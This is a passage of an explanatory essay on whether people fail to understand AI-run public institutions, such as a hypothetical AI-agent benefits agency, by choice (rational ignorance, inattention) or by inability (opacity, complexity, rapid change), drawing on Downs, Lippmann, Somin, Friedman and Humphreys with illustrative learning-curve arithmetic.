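# Rational ignorance and the inability to understand complex AI-driven systems

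## Two reasons why people do not understand a system

A person is rationally ignorant of something when she does not learn it because she expects the benefit to be too small to justify the time, effort or money required. She is unable to understand it when she wants to learn it and makes every feasible effort, but still does not understand it adequately. Writers on democracy have worried about both conditions for a century, mostly in voters. The distinction now matters for institutions that hand their work to artificial intelligence, because a remedy for one condition may not help with the other.

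In a hypothetical city benefits agency, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) make the decisions. They read applications for rent support and emergency food money, check documents, set payment amounts and answer appeals. The agency's stated purpose is to pay every eligible household the full amount the rules allow, on time.

Two residents do not know whether the agency does its job. One is a retired caseworker who sits on its advisory board, may open its case files and audit logs, and could work out the answer in a weekend. She doesn't bother, because the board has thirty members and can only advise, and she would rather spend the time in her garden. The other is a schoolteacher who began looking into the agency after it cut off her brother's rent support. She has spent ten hours a week on it for a year and has read the published rules and several hundred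 decision letters that other claimants sent her, but she still can't tell whether the agency does its job. Both women would answer "don't know" in a survey. A day's pay might well persuade the caseworker to read the files, but it would not help the schoolteacher find the answer.

Real agencies have not gone this far. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan and Nevada use AI to flag possible errors in cases under the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and that West Virginia has bought a similar system. Officials in all three states say human caseworkers still make the decisions. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, a little under $9 a case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders can't tell whether the $150,000 is a good result.

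### What counts as understanding

A person understands a system, in the sense that matters here, if she can judge whether it serves its stated purpose and say what would change its behaviour. She does not have to follow every computation inside it. The caseworker would understand the system if she could report that the agents underpay large families and would stop if the agency corrected one rule about older children. An engineer who could recite the design of the underlying model would still not understand the system if he had no idea how many eligible people it turns away.

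A records request from July 2026 comes close to listing what an outsider needs to know. In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asked the state's health department for the tool's error rates (including those for applicants with limited English), the total numbers of grants and denials, and any audits, all of which bear on whether the tool serves its purpose. The group did not ask for source code, but it did ask for information that bears on what would change the tool's behaviour: the criteria by which it flags or scores an application, the contracts, the procedures for staff review, and whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

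The words "stated purpose" matter in this definition. A new federal law makes most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more pay part of the cost of food aid, and the ACLU of Michigan points out that a wrongful refusal does not count as an error under that rule. A state could therefore lower its official error rate while eligible families went without food aid. Someone who knew only that rate would misjudge the system, even though the rate was accurate.

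Kornhauser observes in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* that people hold much of their knowledge through others. He knows to call a plumber, for example, but knows almost nothing about plumbing. He adds that a person may "know" something in this way and still be unable to act or reason with it. So the caseworker could rely on an auditor's report and still count as understanding the agency, as long as the report let her make the judgement and name what would have to change.

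An institution that looks impossible to understand may just not have been studied hard enough. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes how Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set people's hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. De Liban says that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically. He eventually figured it out on his own. So the fact that nobody at an institution can explain a system is poor evidence that nobody could. But this is one case, told by the winning side, and it concerns a single algorithm rather than an office full of AI agents, so it doesn't show that the schoolteacher would succeed if she kept going.

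### A learning curve

A simple formula separates the causes:

$$q(h) = q_0 + (q_{max} - q_0)(1 - e^{-h/t})$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours a person spends studying the agency, and $q(h)$ is her chance, after those hours, of judging correctly whether it serves its purpose. Her chance before any study is $q_0$. The learning ceiling, $q_{max}$, is the best chance she could reach with unlimited effort. The learning time, $t$, is the number of hours that closes about 63% of the gap between $q_0$ and $q_{max}$. (The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and when $h$ equals $t$ the last bracket comes to $1 - 1/e$, or 0.63.)

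If the caseworker has $q_0 = 0.5$ (a coin toss), $q_{max} = 0.9$ and $t = 10$, ten hours of study would raise her chance to $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.63$, or about 0.75. Returns fall quickly, since the first hour adds almost 0.04 and the eleventh only 0.014. If a chance of 0.8 counts as adequate, she would reach it in just under fourteen hours, which would take up her weekend. The schoolteacher has no access to the files, and her $q_{max}$ is 0.6. She nearly reaches it in the first couple of months, and no amount of further study will take her to 0.8.

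The table gives the results for four versions of the agency. A person who puts in no hours stays at 0.50 in every row.

| Version of the agency | Ceiling | Learning time (hours) | Chance after 10 hours | Chance after a year at 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fairly simple | 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Opaque | 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Complex | 0.9 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Complex, with new agents every four weeks | 0.9 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.53 at best |

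Choice determines $h$, but the choice need not be explicit. Kornhauser asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology and economics has chosen to be ignorant of physics, and we can ask the same about the caseworker and her garden. The caseworker's ignorance is rational if she would give up more by studying than she expects to gain.

Opacity, meaning that a given person cannot know a system's workings, lowers $q_{max}$. It depends on the person as well as the system, so the caseworker and the schoolteacher can have different values of $q_{max}$ for the same agency. Complexity, meaning that a system has so many interacting parts that its behaviour takes very long to learn, lengthens $t$. The schoolteacher could in principle understand the complex agency in the third row, but getting to 0.8 would take her about 690 hours, or about seventeen weeks of full-time work or well over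 a year of her evenings. Whether that makes her unable to understand it depends on how many hours one thinks a person with a job could feasibly give.

Rapid change limits how long she can study a system. If the agency replaces its agents every four weeks, and everything she knew about the old ones goes out of date, she never has more than forty useful hours of study. In the complex agency, forty hours give her almost no understanding, while in the simple one they would bring her to 0.89. A short system lifetime therefore does harm mainly where the learning time is long.

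The curve is only an illustration; nobody has estimated it, and the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Real learning often comes in jumps, when somebody finds the one document that explains the rest. The causes also overlap. A secret that a records request would reveal after some months lengthens $t$ more than it lowers $q_{max}$. A resident who trusted a flattering official figure might start below 0.5. Finally, $q$ covers only the first half of the definition of understanding, since a person can correctly judge that an agency is failing without knowing what would fix it.

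*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) uses a similar model to study elections. Each voter can acquire a signal about which of two alternatives is better for her. The signal is correct with probability $1/2 + x$, where the voter chooses $x$ at a cost $C(x)$ that rises faster as $x$ grows. A voter who acquires no information has a 1/2 chance of being right, as in the curve above, but $x$ can reach 1/2, so a voter who accepts a high enough cost can be certain. A steep cost can stand in for a long learning time, but the model has no ceiling below certainty, so it cannot represent the schoolteacher.

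### Lippmann and Downs

Both diagnoses are older than the computer systems to which people now apply them. The American journalist Walter Lippmann is usually cited for the view that citizens cannot understand the world they live in. In *The phantom public*, Lippmann (1925) likened the private citizen to a "deaf spectator in the back row" who ought to follow the play but can't quite stay awake. In democratic theory, this citizen should have an opinion worth hearing on every public question. Lippmann could not manage this himself, although he spent most of his time on public affairs, and he had never met a president or a professor who came close. He did not think schooling would help, because public problems appear and change faster than teachers can understand them, let alone teach them to children. He thought that nobody understands modern society as a whole and that each group sees only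 its own section.

The same book also gives the other reason. Lippmann noted that the railroads publish accounts and hardly anyone reads them, for the good reason that people have other things to do. He guessed that if radio let everyone listen in on every government commission, they would tune in to the Prince of Wales instead. He combined the two causes in one phrase when he wrote that the voter lacks "the time, the interest or the knowledge" to master the problems of the day.

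Lippmann's argument that understanding is impossible is also mostly about breadth. His citizen fails because he has to keep up with subways in Brooklyn, the Manchurian Railway and rural credit in Montana in the same week. Someone who ignored the other two might master the subways. Lippmann's own failure is therefore good evidence that no one can understand everything a modern state does, but rather weak evidence that no one can understand a single agency.

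Lippmann wrote, "The environment is complex. Man's political capacity is simple", and asked what could bridge the two. Aristotle's answer was to keep the community small and simple enough to match its citizens' capacity. Lippmann thought modern societies could not go back to that. He looked instead for coarse outward signs that would let uninformed people back the right side in a dispute, which is much easier than understanding the dispute.

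The economist Anthony Downs explained political ignorance as a choice. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that a rational person gathers information only while the next piece is worth more to her than the time and effort needed to get it. One vote almost never decides an election, so for most citizens even a little study takes more effort than it is worth, and political ignorance becomes "a highly rational response". This argument does not depend on politics being difficult, so Downs's citizen would not study even a simple agency. She would study it if she had the deciding vote, whereas the citizen in Lippmann's more pessimistic chapters would try to study an agency and fail to understand it.

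Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) takes a more pessimistic view of AI in government, in which no one, not even the engineers, can fully explain the processes behind the most consequential public decisions, such as the refusal of a welfare benefit. But fully explaining a system is harder than judging it and knowing what would change it. A claimant who could see the agency's error rates and its record with people in her position might judge the system quite well without understanding the model's inner reasoning. Marwala argues from the general character of deep learning rather than from cases in which people tried and failed to understand a system, so his essay does not show how common such systems are.

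The two diagnoses also bear on a larger worry, gradual disempowerment, which is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues contrast this with a sudden AI takeover. They expect it to weaken deliberate controls, such as voting and consumer choice, as well as the influence people have because institutions need their work. They also warn that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that people might be unable to understand an AI-driven economy. Both warnings are forecasts of inability, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind the scenarios they describe.

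## How choosing not to learn works

Downs's argument fits on one line. A person has reason to study a public matter only if

$$p \times B \times \Delta q > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, and $B$ is how much better off she would be under the right decision than under the wrong one. $\Delta q$ is how much studying raises her chance of picking the right one, and $c$ is what she gives up to study, mostly time. In a large electorate $p$ is very small, and because the terms on the left are multiplied together, the whole benefit is very small too.

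Suppose the city with the AI-run benefits agency holds a referendum on whether to keep the agents or bring back human caseworkers. In the open and fairly simple version of the agency, ten hours of study raise a resident's chance of judging it correctly from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose also that the right decision is worth $5,000 to her, that she values her time at $25 an hour, and that she has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. Her ten hours cost $250 and bring an expected benefit of $5,000 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000,000, or about a tenth of a cent, so the study would be worthwhile only if it took her less than a fifth of a second.

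One in a million is a guess, but a higher guess doesn't change the result. If a million other residents all voted by tossing coins, her chance of deciding the referendum would be about 1 in 1,250, and the ten hours would be worth a dollar. Concern for other people could change the result. If she cared about each of a million others as much as about herself, she would count their gains too, and even at one in a million her ten hours would be worth $1,250. If she cared a thousandth as much about each of them, the hours would be worth $1.25.

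Downs gave four reasons why a rational person might still become well informed. She may enjoy the subject, expect a nearly tied vote, want to sway other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. The last two apply to the company that sells the city its agents, because its contract depends on the result. It will therefore probably know far more about the agency than the voters do. Downs thought that because information takes time and money to get, politics always favours people with money and a direct stake, even when nobody is foolish or dishonest.

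### Good for each, bad for all

If every resident studied for ten hours and they made their mistakes independently, a majority would almost certainly vote the right way. Each resident would give up time worth $250, and her chance of living under the right decision would rise from one half to nearly one, which is worth $2,500 to her. But she gets that benefit even if only the others study, and not studying saves her $250 worth of time whatever they do. Everybody can reason this way, so nobody studies, and they all end up worse off than if everybody had. Downs called it "collectively rational, but individually irrational" for citizens to inform themselves. People usually solve this kind of problem by agreeing to compulsion, as with taxes for national defence. Downs thought compulsion wouldn't work here because nobody can easily measure how well informed a person is, and there is no agreed rule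 for how much she ought to know.

Most rational ignorance does not harm society as a whole. In *Rational Ignorance*, the legal scholar Somin (2022) describes it as a normal and often desirable response to limited time and mental capacity, and regards voters' ignorance of politics as by far the most significant case in which it does cause such harm. A shopper who doesn't bother to compare phones gets a worse phone, but when a caseworker doesn't read the agency's files, the harm falls mostly on people waiting for rent support.

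Even in politics, voters' ignorance does not necessarily cause collective harm. In Martinelli's model, each voter in a large election learns almost nothing, but whether the election does better than a coin toss depends on the cost of the first bit of information. If it is nearly free, voters lean slightly towards the correct choice, and in a very large electorate these leanings can add up. As the electorate grows, the chance of a correct result settles at about 74 percent in one case where the cost of information rises with the square of its quality, and approaches certainty where it rises with the cube.

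On the learning curve for the agency, even the first minute of study costs money at the full hourly rate. In Martinelli's model, this means nobody in a large enough city learns anything and the referendum is a coin toss. But residents also hear things without trying. Downs's examples were small talk with friends and the newspaper at the barber's, and Martinelli thinks this kind of exposure makes the conditions for his hopeful result fairly realistic.

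The hopeful result also depends on mistakes cancelling out. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) point out in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* that the benefits of adding up many opinions disappear when the errors are not random. If the only thing every resident hears about the agency is a flattering official error rate, they will all err in the same direction, and a larger electorate will not help.

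### Attention as a price and as a limit

Downs's voter pays for the time it takes to find facts and absorb them. Economists have since built a theory around the absorbing alone, which they call rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, started from a limit: a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of finite capacity, in the sense in which engineers speak of the capacity of a telephone line. Most later work puts a price in place of the limit. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, treat as standard, all the information is available, and a person chooses what to process, and how carefully, so as to maximise

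$$E[U] - \lambda I$$

$E[U]$ is the expected value of her decision, $I$ is the amount of information she processes, and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of it, chiefly in mental effort. The unit can be a bit, which is what she gains from a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question on which she was evenly split. If she starts evenly split on whether the agency does its job and ends with a chance $q$ of being right, she has processed

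$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. A chance of 0.75 takes 0.19 bits, a chance of 0.9 takes 0.53, and certainty takes one. If $S$ is the value to her of being right, the best she can do is to process information until

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 2^{S/\lambda}$$

So she pays more attention when the stakes rise or the price falls.

Two hypothetical residents will each decide the agency's future alone, with $5,000 at stake. One can learn as much as she likes about the agency, for about $3,150 per bit of information. The other pays nothing but can't learn more than 0.19 bits, however hard she tries. Both end up with a 0.75 chance of being right. An observer who saw only this one decision could not tell which resident chose not to learn more and which was unable to.

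The mathematics gives the reason. To find the best choice under a fixed limit $\kappa$, one maximises

$$Sq - \lambda\,(I(q) - \kappa)$$

In this expression $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which the person's expected payoff would rise if her limit went up by one bit. It enters the calculation exactly as the price did and leads to the same condition for $q$. The only difference is that the price was given, while $\lambda$ follows from the limit. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the theory's one new parameter in both ways, as a cap on the flow of information to a decision-maker or as a cost per unit that reflects what her attention would be worth on other tasks.

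The two residents respond differently when the problem changes. If the stake doubles to $10,000, the resident who can process more information at a constant effort per bit will do so and reach 0.9, while the one at her limit will stay at 0.75. They also differ when something else needs their attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a model by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque in which investors have a fixed capacity, so trouble in one market draws their attention away from a healthy one and spreads the disturbance. If each unit of information took a constant effort instead, the two markets would be independent. In the city, a resident with a fixed capacity who starts to follow a fight over school closures will lose track of the benefits agency, while a resident whose effort per bit is constant will follow both.

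Rational inattention covers only some kinds of inability. In *Random Discrete Adjustment*, the decision-maker is limited by her own attention, not by information being hidden from her. That describes the caseworker, who has the files in front of her. The schoolteacher has no access to the case files, and more mental capacity would not change that. She is more like an oil prospector, who can learn what is underground only by drilling. Maćkowiak and colleagues take that example from Sims as a case the theory does not fit.

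The theory also explains why people may not look at information that is available to them. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who is already so confident about an applicant that he hires or rejects her without reading any further. Suppose reading about the agency takes enough effort that a resident would stop once she had a 0.75 chance of being right. If she is already 80 percent sure that the agency does its job, she will read nothing, even if her confidence is unfounded. People with wrong starting beliefs also choose the wrong things to attend to, so the original mistake does more damage than it would if they received information without having to choose it. An error rate that makes the agency look better than it is could mislead residents and make them too confident to check.

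Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had a chance to learn what is worth looking at. They are less sure it works for new, one-time decisions. A referendum on AI caseworkers would be a decision of this second kind.

### Shortcuts

A resident who could learn how to vote from a trusted source in a few seconds would not need to spend ten hours on the files. According to Gibbons's *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, scholars including Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins hold that people can become well informed by relying on parties, opinion leaders and the press. Downs thought party ideologies worked this way. Comparing every policy of every party would take far too long, so voters compare a few broad pictures of the good society instead. Parties have some reason to stick to those pictures, because voters desert a party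 that looks unreliable.

Lau and Redlawsk watched people use five such shortcuts in a mock presidential campaign: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, standing in the polls, and appearance. Almost everyone used at least some of them at times, and people relied on them more when the choice was complex. A "correct" vote was the one a person would cast if fully informed. Shortcuts generally made a correct vote more likely among participants who knew a lot about politics, but less likely among novices.

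A newer experiment suggests why. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, asked state legislators and an online sample of the public to predict how six randomly chosen members of the US House of Representatives had voted on prominent bills. Participants saw each member's party, which was informative, and a varying number of other details, which were not. Even the most attentive members of the public did badly, while the legislators did much better. There was some evidence that the uninformative details made both groups' predictions worse. Even to use a cue as simple as a party label, a person has to know or work out which party supports the bill.

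In a related objection, which Gibbons accepts, Somin argues that finding out which shortcuts are reliable takes much of the time and effort they were meant to save. A shortcut reduces the cost term in Downs's inequality, but with one chance in a million of deciding the vote, a resident can't justify even a minute's search for a good one. She will mostly use whatever she comes across without looking. That can be good enough where the cues are familiar. Lau and Redlawsk cite their own earlier estimate that about 75 percent of voters in recent US presidential elections voted correctly.

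A resident judging the benefits agency has no cue as familiar as a party label. She might rely on the official error rate, the seller's advertising, a claimants' group or an auditor. The official rate doesn't count wrongful refusals. If she knows this, she will trust the auditor or the claimants' group more. If she doesn't, the rate is the obvious choice, and she will feel informed after relying on it.

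### Ignorance that nobody chose

Downs's inequality describes someone who knows at least roughly how little her vote counts. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that most voters have ever thought about it. People who have never considered the odds can't have decided to stay ignorant because of them. In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013), part of an online Cato Unbound debate about Somin's book *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, Friedman noted that about 70 percent of American voters think their votes really matter and 89 percent call influencing policy an important reason for voting. In each of his political science courses, at most one or two students had heard that a single vote may not be decisive.

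Friedman also argued that voters don't think they are ignorant. In a Pew poll from July 2012, four months before the presidential election, 90 percent of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama to decide how to vote, and 69 percent said the same about Mitt Romney. In his view, most voters don't know that society is complicated. They think good policies are easy to recognise, so they see no reason to look further. This is radical ignorance, in which a person doesn't learn something because she doesn't know there is anything to learn.

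The fact that people vote at all is awkward for Downs's theory, since a vote that almost never matters seems hardly worth the trip. Somin's way out, in a formula that Gunn, in *Looking But Not Seeing*, reproduces, is to give the voter a little altruism:

$$U_V = D \times \frac{300\text{ million}/1000}{100\text{ million}} - C_V$$

$U_V$ is the value of voting, $C_V$ is its cost, and $D$ is what each American gains if the better candidate wins. The voter cares a thousandth as much about others as about herself, and her chance of deciding the election is one in 100 million.

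If the gain is $5,000 per person, the vote is worth $15 before costs. That justifies a quick trip to the polls but not weeks of reading, so the formula can explain why people vote without studying. Gunn finds it implausible that voters intuitively grasp a formula that takes Somin two pages to explain. Friedman objects that a voter who can estimate the gain even vaguely must believe she can already tell which candidate is better, so by her own standards she is not underinformed.

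Somin argues in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* that people might overlook obscure information by accident, but that accident can't explain ignorance of basic facts that voters themselves consider relevant. In 2010, two-thirds of Americans did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most called the economy the most important issue in the election. Ignorance can also be rational without deliberate calculation. People traded according to comparative advantage long before economists described it, and they similarly accept weaker evidence for opinions that have no consequences. Somin was happy to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of the others, but he would have studied the matter much more carefully if he alone had been choosing the Oscar winner.

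That example makes his theory testable. It predicts that an average voter would start to study if she learned that she would sit on a small committee to pick the next president. The numbers for the agency lead to the same prediction. A resident of the big city should not study at all. If she sat on a panel of eleven, and the other ten voted as if by coin toss, she would have about one chance in four of deciding the result and should study for nearly seven hours. If she decided alone, she should study for about twenty-one hours. Somin adds that jurors outperform voters partly because their votes count for a great deal.

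In his Cato Unbound rejoinder, *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior*, Friedman compared Somin's appeals to intuition to the epicycles that astronomers added to save the idea that the sun goes round the earth. He granted that a juror might study more, but said she would do so to justify herself to the other jurors, not because she had felt underinformed before. A panel whose members voted in secret and never had to explain themselves would test the two accounts, because they would have a reason to study harder only if Somin were right.

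Somin and Friedman both also used the internet as evidence. Somin argued that after decades of rising education and ever cheaper information, people could hardly be unaware that there was a lot they didn't know, yet political knowledge had barely improved. Friedman replied that if voters were weighing costs against benefits, a fall in the cost should have reduced their ignorance. This reply seems to fail in the agency example, where the resident would still be paying $2.50 for a tenth of a cent even if the internet cut the cost of study by 99 percent. Downs's theory therefore predicts almost no improvement until learning becomes practically free. Friedman's theory also predicts no improvement, because people who think they know enough won't look things up, however easy it is. The flat trend in political knowledge therefore doesn't favour either theory.

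Friedman's surveys are evidence against any theory in which voters consciously work out that their votes are worthless. They are weaker evidence against rational inattention, in which a person who is already confident will not look. In the rejoinder, Friedman says that people "more or less deliberately" skip whatever they assume is unimportant, which is close to what the confident employer does. The remaining disagreement is over whether people can judge what they are missing. Kevin Corcoran, writing about Friedman's later work for Econlib, says that to decide that information isn't worth having, you would already need to know what it is. That seems too strong for the caseworker. She knows that the audit logs exist and roughly what she would learn from them, so she can judge whether they are worth reading, as one can judge a book from its cover and a couple of reviews. But Corcoran's point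 holds for a bus driver in the same city who has never heard that AI agents handle the claims.

The dispute matters because the two sides see different remedies for ignorance. Somin thinks inadvertent ignorance would be easier to reduce, since warnings might work as they did for smoking, whereas people who have chosen ignorance need a reason to choose otherwise. Friedman and Anthony Evans wrote in 2011 that incentives cannot affect radical ignorance.

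### Rational and radical at once

Gibbons thinks both sides are partly right. A person can be rationally ignorant without having any view about her chance of deciding an election. She only needs to be able to learn about politics and consistently prefer to do something else, perhaps because politics bores her or makes her anxious. He guesses that this explains much ignorance of basic facts, which people often hear mentioned and don't follow up. Radical ignorance explains more of what people don't know about obscure subjects, such as the academic debate over John Locke's theory of property, which most people have never heard of. One person can be ignorant in both ways about different things.

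A person can be ignorant in both ways about the same thing. Psychologists have found that people respond to incentives without noticing it. If the bus driver never thinks about the benefits agency because nothing in his life rewards doing so, his ignorance is a response to incentives, and he is also unaware of it. This reconciles the theories, but it stretches the word "rational", which could then cover nearly any ignorance that would go away if the rewards were different. How many people ever considered learning is still an open question, which Gibbons treats as one to be settled by evidence.

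Gibbons's argument about cures doesn't depend on the answer. Evans and Friedman thought that incentives can't get radically ignorant people to learn, because people can't want information they don't know exists. But when someone is offered money to learn a particular fact, she also finds out that there is a fact to learn. If the city offered the caseworker and the bus driver $400 each for a correct report on whether the agency pays eligible households in full, she would go back to the files she had decided to ignore, and he would find out that the files existed. Evans and Friedman concede that direct payment is the easiest case for incentives, though they think it rare. Experiments that pay people for right answers give Gibbons some support.

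The offer works on the bus driver because it specifies which fact to learn. Gibbons contrasts it with foot voting, Somin's proposal to let people choose a government by moving elsewhere. Someone choosing between two cities has good reason to search widely because her decision is sure to count, but nothing tells her what to search for. People paid to pass a test know what to search for, but they learn little else. If the city paid residents to learn the official error rate, both the caseworker and the bus driver would learn it, but neither would hear about the wrongful refusals that the rate leaves out. Payment can remove radical ignorance only of things that the person who sets the test already knows about.

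Gibbons then turns to complexity, which he thinks matters more than whether the ignorance is rational or radical. Most people would never play the drums as well as Tomas Haake, however much money they were offered. Similarly, a well-paid, highly motivated person may still fail to predict how a policy change will affect a complex society. This argument can be tested on the agency using the learning curve. The table describes a resident who alone decides the agency's future, with $5,000 at stake and her time still worth $25 an hour. It also shows how much the city would have to pay to cover her hours if it wanted her to reach a 0.8 chance of judging the agency correctly.

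| Version of the agency | Value to her of the first hour | Hours she would choose | Chance she would reach | Pay needed for a chance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fairly simple | $190 | 21 | 0.85 | About $350 |
| Opaque | $48 | 7 | 0.55 | No amount is enough |
| Complex | $4 | 0 | 0.50 | About $17,300 |
| Complex, with new agents every four weeks | $4 | 0 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

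Gibbons is right that the labels matter less than the system. The pay needed is the same whether the resident decided to ignore the agency or had never heard of it, but it varies greatly from one row to the next. In the last row, she would need about 690 hours before the agents changed, but four weeks contain only 672, including nights.

But opacity can also prevent money from buying understanding, as it does with the opaque agency, which is no more complex than the simple one. The complex agency can be understood for the price of a used car if it stays the same for long enough. The comparison with Haake doesn't separate the cases where money helps from those where it doesn't, because an amateur might fall short of him for lack of talent or for lack of twenty years' practice, and money can buy practice.

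The complex agency also shows how hard it can be to distinguish choosing not to learn from being unable to. The resident there has the deciding vote, which in Downs's theory should lead her to become informed. She still does not study, because the first hour costs $25 and teaches her so little that it is worth only $4. Her ignorance is as rational as that of the caseworker, who ignores the agency because her own opinion counts for so little.

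## How complexity, opacity and speed prevent understanding

Suppose the city paid the resident for every hour she spent studying the agency, for as long as she liked. She might still fail to understand it, and lack of reward could no longer explain why. She might have no way to see how the agency works. It might have so many interacting parts that she couldn't learn them all in her working life, or it might change and act faster than she could study it.

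How much complexity, opacity and speed prevent understanding depends on who is trying to understand the system. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, wrote that nobody can follow a language model's steps as it runs. A reader asked whether the same was true of his iPhone, refrigerator and mountain bike, since he didn't know how any of them worked. Another reader replied that the first reader's ignorance was irrelevant, because when a mountain bike breaks, somebody in the trade can usually trace the defect. A citizen's failure to understand a system is poor evidence that a team with money and legal powers would also fail, so anyone who argues that people can't understand a system has to say whether they mean a citizen with a job, a specialist, such a team, or any human at all without a machine's help.

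### Not knowing and not being able to know

Philosophers usually start from two definitions of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all.

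The weaker definition includes people who haven't looked. By that definition, the agency is opaque to the retired caseworker until she looks into how it works, which she could do in a weekend. The schoolteacher falls between the two definitions. She can't get into the case files through her own effort, but nothing in her nature stops her from understanding them, and with access she would probably manage fairly well.

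Both definitions also require a person to know *all* the relevant parts, which is demanding, and they don't specify which parts are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people want different things from a model, often with no common standard for what they need to know. An engineer repairing the benefits agents needs to know far more about them than an auditor checking whether they underpay large families, so the same agents could be essentially opaque to the engineer but not to the auditor.

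Humphreys said that most scientific simulations involve computations too fast and complex for people, even working together, to repeat or follow in practice. He called it a philosophical fantasy to reply that people could in principle do the sums without a computer. The learning curve separates what people could understand in principle from what they can understand in practice. A person could in principle understand a system with a ceiling of 0.9 and a learning time of a million hours, but never will in practice. Humphreys would presumably call such a system essentially opaque. On the learning curve it counts as complex, which is a more hopeful description because somebody may find a way to shorten the learning time.

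Scientists run many simulations because nobody can solve the equations on paper. Humphreys wrote that if mathematicians invented a new class of functions that solved them, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. Human nature would be the same, and people still couldn't follow the old computation, but they would have another way to reach the result that they could follow. Humans may therefore be able to understand what a process produces even if no human can follow the process itself.

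### What would remove each kind of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scores and fraud detectors. First, companies and governments deliberately keep some workings secret. Second, some workings are opaque to people without technical training. The third form comes from the way machine learning operates and the scale it needs to be useful.

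Disclosure removes secrecy. For example, Michigan could publish how often its food-aid tool wrongly flags a case. A resident can overcome the opacity that comes from lack of training by studying or by asking a friend who has studied. On the curve, lack of training appears as a long learning time if she could get the training, and as a low ceiling on her understanding if she never will.

Disclosure and study may not help with the opacity of machine learning itself. If the city published every number in the agents' underlying model, the schoolteacher could download billions of them. A computer scientist could explain to her what each number does in the arithmetic, and they might still have no idea why the agents cut off her brother's rent support. Greif cites Burrell's point that what makes a machine learning model perform well conflicts with what makes it readable. Engineers adjust the numbers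 until the model gives good answers, and that procedure does not reward readability.

People can easily mistake one form for another. The Arkansas home-care algorithm seemed impossible to explain for a year and a half, until one determined lawyer worked out how it operated.

On all these accounts, opacity arises partly because the person lacks access, training or mental capacity. Alvarado (2021) argued in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower's limits and would remain however those limits changed. Suppose the benefits agency's agents passed applications back and forth and kept no record of which document had settled a case. Even a genius with full access and unlimited time would know no more about an old refusal than the bus driver does, because the evidence would be gone. The city could improve anyone's understanding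 only by changing the system.

Greif, by contrast, treats opacity as a relation between a system and somebody who wants to know about it. In his view, even essential opacity means that a particular person has no realistic way around real-world constraints. He could also describe the missing records as a constraint, one that applies to everyone. Under either description, the city needs to know whether better-trained or better-equipped auditors would learn more. If they would not, money for auditors is wasted until the agents start keeping records.

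Greif also explains why computer models would be hard to understand even if they were less complex. The builder of a traditional model chooses its parts because they resemble something, as a brushstroke in a picture may stand for a branch. A computer uses the same few basic operations to model the weather, a queue or a family's income, so a person can follow the operations without knowing what they represent. Greif borrows Florian Boge's distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. A claimants' group that doesn't know how the agents compute a payment might still notice, from a thousand decision letters, that they ignore children over sixteen. An engineer might trace the computation of one payment from end to end and not notice this.

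### The barriers on the learning curve

In three more versions of the agency, a resident again starts with a 0.5 chance of judging it correctly, and the city pays her to study full time.

Suppose first that the agency publishes only its rules, so her ceiling is 0.55. Endless study would then gain her 0.05. If her learning time is ten hours, she has most of that gain by the second day, and studying for the rest of her career adds almost nothing.

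Now suppose that everything is public and her ceiling is 0.9, but the agency is so complex that her learning time is 5,000 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours gains her

$$0.4 \times (1 - e^{-2000/5000}) \approx 0.13$$

and leaves her at 0.63. She would need about 6,900 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to reach the 0.8 that counts as adequate.

Finally, suppose that the agency is simple and open, with a learning time of ten hours, but its engineers rewrite it each time she has studied it for two. She gains

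$$0.4 \times (1 - e^{-2/10}) \approx 0.07$$

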